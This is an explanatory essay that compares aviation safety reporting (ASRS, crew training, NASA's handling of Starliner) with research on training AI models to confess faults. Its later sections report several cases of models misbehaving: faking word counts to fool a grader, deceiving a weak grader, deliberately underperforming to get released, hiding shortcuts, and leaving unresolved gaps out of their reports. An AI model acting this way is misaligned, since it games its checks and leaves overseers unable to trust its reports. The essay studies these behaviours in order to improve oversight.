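In October 1974 a United Airlines crew approaching Dulles airport, near Washington, misunderstood a clearance from air traffic control, descended too early and narrowly missed a mountain. United told its own pilots, but there was no system for telling pilots at other airlines. Six weeks later the crew of TWA Flight 514 made the same mistake on the same approach and hit the mountain, killing everyone on board. The crash led to the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), which began in April 1976 and has received over 2.3 million reports, according to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026).

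### How the aviation system handles a report

Pilots have good reason not to admit mistakes to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which can fine them and suspend their licenses. The FAA therefore pays for a safety reporting system but leaves NASA to run it. *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021), the FAA circular that sets out the rules, says that the FAA will not ask who filed a report and that NASA will not tell the FAA.

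If a pilot accidentally climbs 400 feet above an assigned altitude and files a report, two analysts read it within five working days, according to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*. One of them may call the pilot for more detail, because a strip at the top of the form gives the pilot's name. NASA then date-stamps the strip and returns it to the pilot without keeping a copy. It also deletes anything else that could identify the people involved, and eventually destroys the original report. The system is therefore confidential but not quite anonymous, since the analysts can contact the pilot for a short time.

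The pilot may need the strip later if the FAA learns of the climb some other way, such as from radar. The FAA can still record a violation, but it will not fine the pilot or suspend the license if:

- the violation was inadvertent;
- it did not involve a crime, an accident or a lack of competence;
- the FAA had not found the pilot in violation during the previous five years; and
- the pilot can prove that they filed within ten days of the violation, or of when they should have known about it.

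NASA passes reports of crimes and accidents to the authorities with the names attached. A pilot who broke a rule on purpose gets no waiver of the penalty, although the FAA cannot use the report as evidence. Pilots therefore probably have the least incentive to report deliberate shortcuts, including those that a group has come to see as normal.

NASA cannot order anyone to fix a problem, so when a report describes a hazard, its analysts send an alert, without names, to an organization that can. After a 2023 alert about confusing taxiway markings at Los Angeles, the airport agreed to enlarge a painted "X" and move it closer to the runway edge. Another alert led the FAA to find that two of its charts showed different directions for a holding pattern. NASA also publishes a monthly newsletter and a searchable database, so pilots at one airline can read about a near miss at another.

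### What the reports can show

A single report can reveal a hazard, but the number of reports is a poor measure of safety because people choose whether to file and nobody checks most of what they write. The FAA advises against using the data to determine trends, but says it could be very effective for identifying hazards that need further study.

The number of reports depends on how many incidents happen and what share of them people report. If incidents fell by 20% while the share reported rose from 10% to 15%, the number of reports would rise by 20% (0.8 × 1.5 = 1.2). People can therefore interpret either a rise or a fall in reports as good news. NASA called its record number of reports in 2023 a sign of a healthy safety culture, according to AVweb's *NASA Says ASRS Record Numbers Reflect 'Healthy Safety Culture'*. When a separate program for charter operators received fewer reports in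 2025, the Air Charter Safety Foundation's *2025 ASAP Annual Safety Overview* also called that an encouraging sign, though the foundation planned to check for "Reporting Fatigue". Both interpretations may be right, but as with Edmondson's hospital units, the counts alone are not enough to confirm them.

NASA once tried to measure how often incidents happen by surveying airline pilots instead of relying on the reports they chose to submit. The National Academies reviewed the survey in 2009 and recommended against using its published data for rates or trends. GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, gave a more favorable assessment, calling the project a successful proof of concept that needed revision.

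The system has contributed to important changes, including the 1981 "sterile cockpit" rule, which restricts nonessential activity during critical parts of a flight. But NASA acknowledges that no one can know how many accidents the system has prevented.

### Training crews and inviting dissent

A copilot who sees the captain descending toward a mountain must speak up immediately, not file a report for an analyst to read later. Airlines therefore teach crew resource management, which includes training junior crew members to challenge captains and captains to listen. Fatal airline accidents are so rare that a trial could hardly show whether the training prevents them. Hospitals have adopted similar training, and things go wrong there often enough to test whether it helps.

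*A meta-analysis of the effectiveness of crew resource management training in acute care domains* (O'Dea, O'Connor and Keogh, 2014) pooled 20 studies. The training improved behavior by 1.25 standard deviations and knowledge by 1.05, both large effects, but attitudes by only 0.22. The studies provided too little evidence to say whether patients did better.

Two larger studies that did measure patient outcomes had conflicting results. In 2007 Nielsen and colleagues reported a trial that randomly assigned 15 maternity units to receive teamwork training or not. The share of deliveries with a bad outcome fell from 9.0% to 8.3% in the trained units and from 9.4% to 7.2% in the others, so the training had no detectable benefit. In 2010 Neily and colleagues reported that surgical deaths fell by 18% at 74 US veterans' hospitals that had trained their staff, compared with 7% at 34 that had not yet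 trained theirs. But this study was not randomized, and the trained hospitals started with a higher death rate, which gave them more room to improve. They had also introduced briefings and checklists, so speaking up may not explain the larger drop.

What a senior person says beforehand can greatly affect whether juniors speak up. In a 2014 trial by Barzallo Salazar and colleagues, 55 medical students assisted at a simulated operation in which the surgeon gave a mistaken instruction. When the surgeon had encouraged them to speak up, 82% challenged the mistake, compared with 30% when the surgeon had discouraged them. The trial had no neutral surgeon, so it cannot show how much of the difference came from encouragement. By contrast, in a 2016 trial by Raemer and colleagues, practicing anesthesiologists who attended a workshop on speaking up were not detectably more likely to challenge colleagues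 in a simulated operation.

Simply asking for criticism may not have a lasting effect. Coutifaris and Grant (2022), in *Taking Your Team Behind the Curtain*, randomly assigned some leaders to ask their teams for feedback and others to share criticism they had already received. A year later, psychological safety had improved only in the teams whose leaders shared criticism. Perhaps a leader who has admitted a fault finds it harder to be offended when someone points one out.

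The evidence on anonymous reporting lines is weaker because companies choose whether and how to run them. *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems* (Stubben and Welch, 2020) found that US companies whose employees used internal reporting systems more had fewer lawsuits and paid smaller fines. The reports may have let managers fix problems early, or well-run companies may tend to have both more reports and fewer lawsuits. Anonymity can ease fear of reprisal, but it doesn't help when people stay silent because they think reporting is futile.

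### NASA's technical authority and Starliner

The Columbia Accident Investigation Board wanted engineers to have decision-making power as well as a way to raise concerns. It recommended an independent technical authority that would control all waivers of technical requirements and decide what counted as an anomaly. NASA headquarters would fund it directly, and it would have no responsibility for cost or schedule. Such a body could have refused to reclassify the October 2002 foam loss as a mere "action". NASA eventually set up separate lines of authority for engineering, safety, and health, along with a formal process for appealing disagreements to higher levels.

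The first crewed flight of Boeing's Starliner capsule in June 2024 tested these arrangements. Thrusters failed as the capsule approached the International Space Station, and the two astronauts lost full control of it. They regained control and docked. NASA later judged Starliner unsafe for their return, and they came home in a different spacecraft nine months after launch. In February 2026 the agency published a 311-page investigation and classified the flight as a Type A mishap, its most serious category (SpacePolicyOnline, *NASA Classifies Starliner CFT as Type-A Mishap, Leadership Changes Coming*, 2026).

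Starliner's managers had wanted to fly. According to The Space Review, Jared Isaacman, NASA's administrator, said witnesses routinely believed that the program's management "could only succeed if Starliner launched". Tests before the capsule's first uncrewed flight in 2019 had already shown that its thrusters might exceed their qualified temperature limits. Michigan Public (2026) reports that the investigation called the leadership "overly risk-tolerant", and that Isaacman said more than 30 launch attempts had led to schedule pressure and "decision fatigue".

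People disagreed openly about how to bring the Starliner crew home. Roulette, reporting for Reuters, describes yelling matches between Boeing and NASA officials. According to KQ2, one NASA worker told the investigators that the meetings were "emotionally charged and unproductive". Michael Roberto, who studied the Columbia accident with Amy Edmondson, thinks that many of the same difficulties with dissent and bad news had returned (*NASA Issues Investigative Report About Starliner Failure*, 2026). He is probably right about the program as a whole, but in this case, unlike Columbia, the doubters made themselves heard, and NASA sent the capsule back without the crew.

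The decision to launch Starliner casts more doubt on the idea of a technical authority. Isaacman said that NASA's limited involvement in Boeing's work had left it without the knowledge it needed to certify the spacecraft with confidence. Independent funding does not solve that problem, because engineers who answer to headquarters may still depend on the contractor to learn how the thrusters behave. In its 2025 annual report, NASA's safety panel listed technical authority among the factors behind the agency's biggest challenges, according to NASA. That suggests the arrangement was not working well, though it does not establish what the authority did about Starliner.

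NASA has at least delayed Starliner's next crewed flight until 2028 because the capsule needs further safety redesigns, according to Fortune's *NASA will try again with Boeing's space capsule* (2026).

### Training a model to confess

OpenAI has tried to make disclosure safe for an AI model by scoring it separately from the model's answer. In *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025), a version of GPT-5 Thinking answers a user as usual. A message then tells it to write a confession, a report on how well the answer followed the model's instructions. The confession lists everything the answer should have done, assesses whether it did each thing, and describes any uncertainties or difficult judgments.

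During training, one score covers the answer's correctness, helpfulness and other qualities. A separate grader scores the confession only for honesty, and that score never affects the reward for the answer. A model that cheats on a test can therefore admit it without losing any of the reward it got for cheating.

In one example, a user asked for a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The model wrote "(12)" or "(18)" after each sentence even though the counts were wrong, apparently to persuade the grader. It then admitted in the confession that it had not met the requirement.

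Across tests designed to provoke bad behavior, the model broke its instructions and failed to confess in an average of 4.4% of cases. That is a share of all answers, including those in which the model had nothing to confess. If half of the answers had broken an instruction, the model would have failed to confess in about 9% of those. OpenAI found that most of these failures came from confusion, either because the instructions were ambiguous or because the model did not realize it had made a mistake.

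OpenAI also trained a model with a weak grader that was bad at counting words. The model learned to fool the grader about its answers, but its confessions became more accurate, even though the same grader scored them. Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026) explain why in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*. On a hard programming task, honest code might have a 10% chance of passing the tests and a hack a 50% chance, so hacking has the higher expected reward. After hacking, the model can deny it or show the grader how it was done. If a denial fools the grader half of the time, confessing has the higher expected reward as long as the grader accepts a true confession more than half of the time. A confession that points to the exact line of code is easy for the grader to check.

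This argument is convincing for flagrant cheating but less so for subtle faults. Suppose an agent leaves an inconvenient result out of a long analysis, then says it has nothing to report. The grader would have to find the omission to know that this is false, which may be as hard as checking the whole analysis. If the grader accepts such denials 95% of the time, the agent has little to gain by admitting the omission.

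In the January 2026 follow-up, Barak and colleagues compared confessions before and after training. Training changed little when the model had done nothing wrong. When it had misbehaved, training made it more likely to admit that it had broken a particular requirement, where previously it had often only expressed uncertainty. The results got worse on one test, in which a high score would stop the developer from releasing the model, giving it a reason to perform badly on purpose. The model usually admitted giving wrong answers but did not explain that it was trying to keep its score low enough to be released. Confessions also have a fixed structure, so a model may answer honestly about every listed item and still omit a problem that nobody thought to ask about.

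Asking for a separate account seems to accomplish much less when the model hasn't been trained to give one. In *A Concurrent Structured Record Mirrored the Prose It Accompanied*, Rocchia (2026) gave GPT-5.6 Sol 100 logs of an agent's work in which a database had accepted a query but never returned the results needed to answer the user's question. The model had to answer and then fill in a record that included a section for anything unresolved. In 70 of the 100 cases, it wrote that nothing was unresolved, and whenever its answer omitted the gap, its record did too. Yet when asked directly, it had correctly recognized that data was missing in every one of these logs. The study tested only one kind of task, and the model wrote its record along with the answer, whereas OpenAI's model confesses afterwards.

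### What protection means for pilots and for models

ASRS and confession training both separate the consequences of disclosing a fault from the consequences of the fault itself. In Levitt and Snyder's model, the principal has to do something similar by paying an agent who reports that a project is failing.

Feng, Goodman and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?*, show what can happen without this separation. They trained a small model 20 times to solve arithmetic puzzles, rewarding only correct solutions. The finished models solved between 34% and 49% of the puzzles, but admitted between 26% and 90% of their failures. Rounding differences too small to change the training objective were enough to make a model more or less likely to admit failure.

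Their experiments also tested something very like immunity for admitting failure. When an attempt fails, this kind of training makes everything in it less likely, including a sentence that admits the failure. In a pilot with three pairs of training runs, Feng and colleagues shielded the admission from that penalty, and models admitted failure more often, by an average of 19 percentage points. But larger experiments did not show that the shield reliably made disclosure more consistent between runs. Penalizing models for drifting from their original behavior on failed attempts improved consistency more, though it reduced the smaller models' success at the puzzles.

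The comparison to aviation has limits. A model that cheats and confesses keeps the reward for cheating and earns another for confessing. If the FAA offered pilots the same terms, they could ignore altitude rules to save fuel, report the violation and keep the savings. The FAA prevents this by excluding deliberate violations and recent offenders. OpenAI cannot exclude deliberate cheating, because that is what it most wants the model to disclose. The model still has no reason to misbehave just so it can confess, since a truthful report of good behavior also scores well.

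Pilots have to believe the promise of protection, so it matters that ASRS has never breached confidentiality under NASA. A model doesn't have to believe the promise, because training affects it through the scores it actually gets. This makes the protection easier to provide but also easier to remove by accident. If developers used confessions to find shortcuts and then penalized them in later training, admitting a shortcut would again lead to a penalty. Google saw a similar problem in the Gemini training run described earlier, when a model penalized for mentioning shortcuts in its written reasoning took more of them without saying so.

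Confession training also changes the model that does the work, so it could in principle affect the answers. *Split Personality Training* (2026) avoids this by putting the honest reporter in an add-on that stays off while the main model works. Neither design can help a model report a fault it has not noticed, just as ASRS could not have collected reports from the Army pilots over the Potomac who never knew how close they had come to an airplane.

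### When reports bury one another

If disclosure becomes safe and easy, the people who receive the reports may get more than they can read properly. ASRS handled about 400 reports a month in its early days and now generally gets more than 10,000. In an older InvestigateWest article, the ASRS director said the program's funding had been flat since 1997, and about ten part-time experts were reviewing all the reports.

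False alarms can also make people stop responding. In *Human probability matching behaviour in response to alarms of varying reliability*, Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995) found that about 90% of participants responded to alarms roughly as often as the alarms were true. If only a quarter of alarms were real, these participants ignored about three-quarters of all alarms, presumably including some real ones. In *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, Simmons and Sutter (2009) estimated that tornadoes killed 12% to 29% more people where the share of warnings that were false was one standard deviation higher.

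ASRS handles its volume of reports by sorting them. Analysts categorize every report, choose only some for full analysis, and combine reports of the same event. They send urgent alerts separately from less urgent notices. In February 2026, ASRS received 8,846 reports and issued 36 alerts, so the organizations that receive alerts see only a small fraction of what is reported.

Sorting reports helps only while the reviewers can keep up. Suppose 10 of 1,000 reports are serious, and a quick screen picks out 90% of the serious ones and 10% of the rest. It passes on 108 reports, and reviewers who have time for 200 will find nine of the ten serious problems. If a campaign to encourage reporting brings in 5,000 reports, of which 20 are serious, the same screen passes on 516. Reviewers who choose 200 of those at random will find about seven serious problems, fewer than before, even though twice as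 many were reported.

The remedy in this example is to hire reviewers or improve the screen, since discouraging reports would also discourage the ten new serious ones. More communication can also fail to give people the information they need. Scientific American reported that staff on the ground during the Starliner flight felt overwhelmed by frequent meetings and were worried about data transparency.

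AI agents could easily produce more admissions than anyone wants to read, but they can be more candid without raising more false alarms. Rocchia also tested the model on copies of the logs in which the query had returned its results. Automated judges found no false claims of missing data in 400 answers or in 200 of the accompanying records. An automated monitor could read a model's confessions and pass on only the worrying ones, but it would add another level at which a warning could get lost.

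A developer can check such a monitor by reading a random sample of the reports it discards. If a sample of 300 contains nothing serious, the rule of three gives an upper bound of about 1% on the share of discarded reports that are serious. In the example above, where the screen discards 4,484 reports, up to about 45 serious ones could still go unread.
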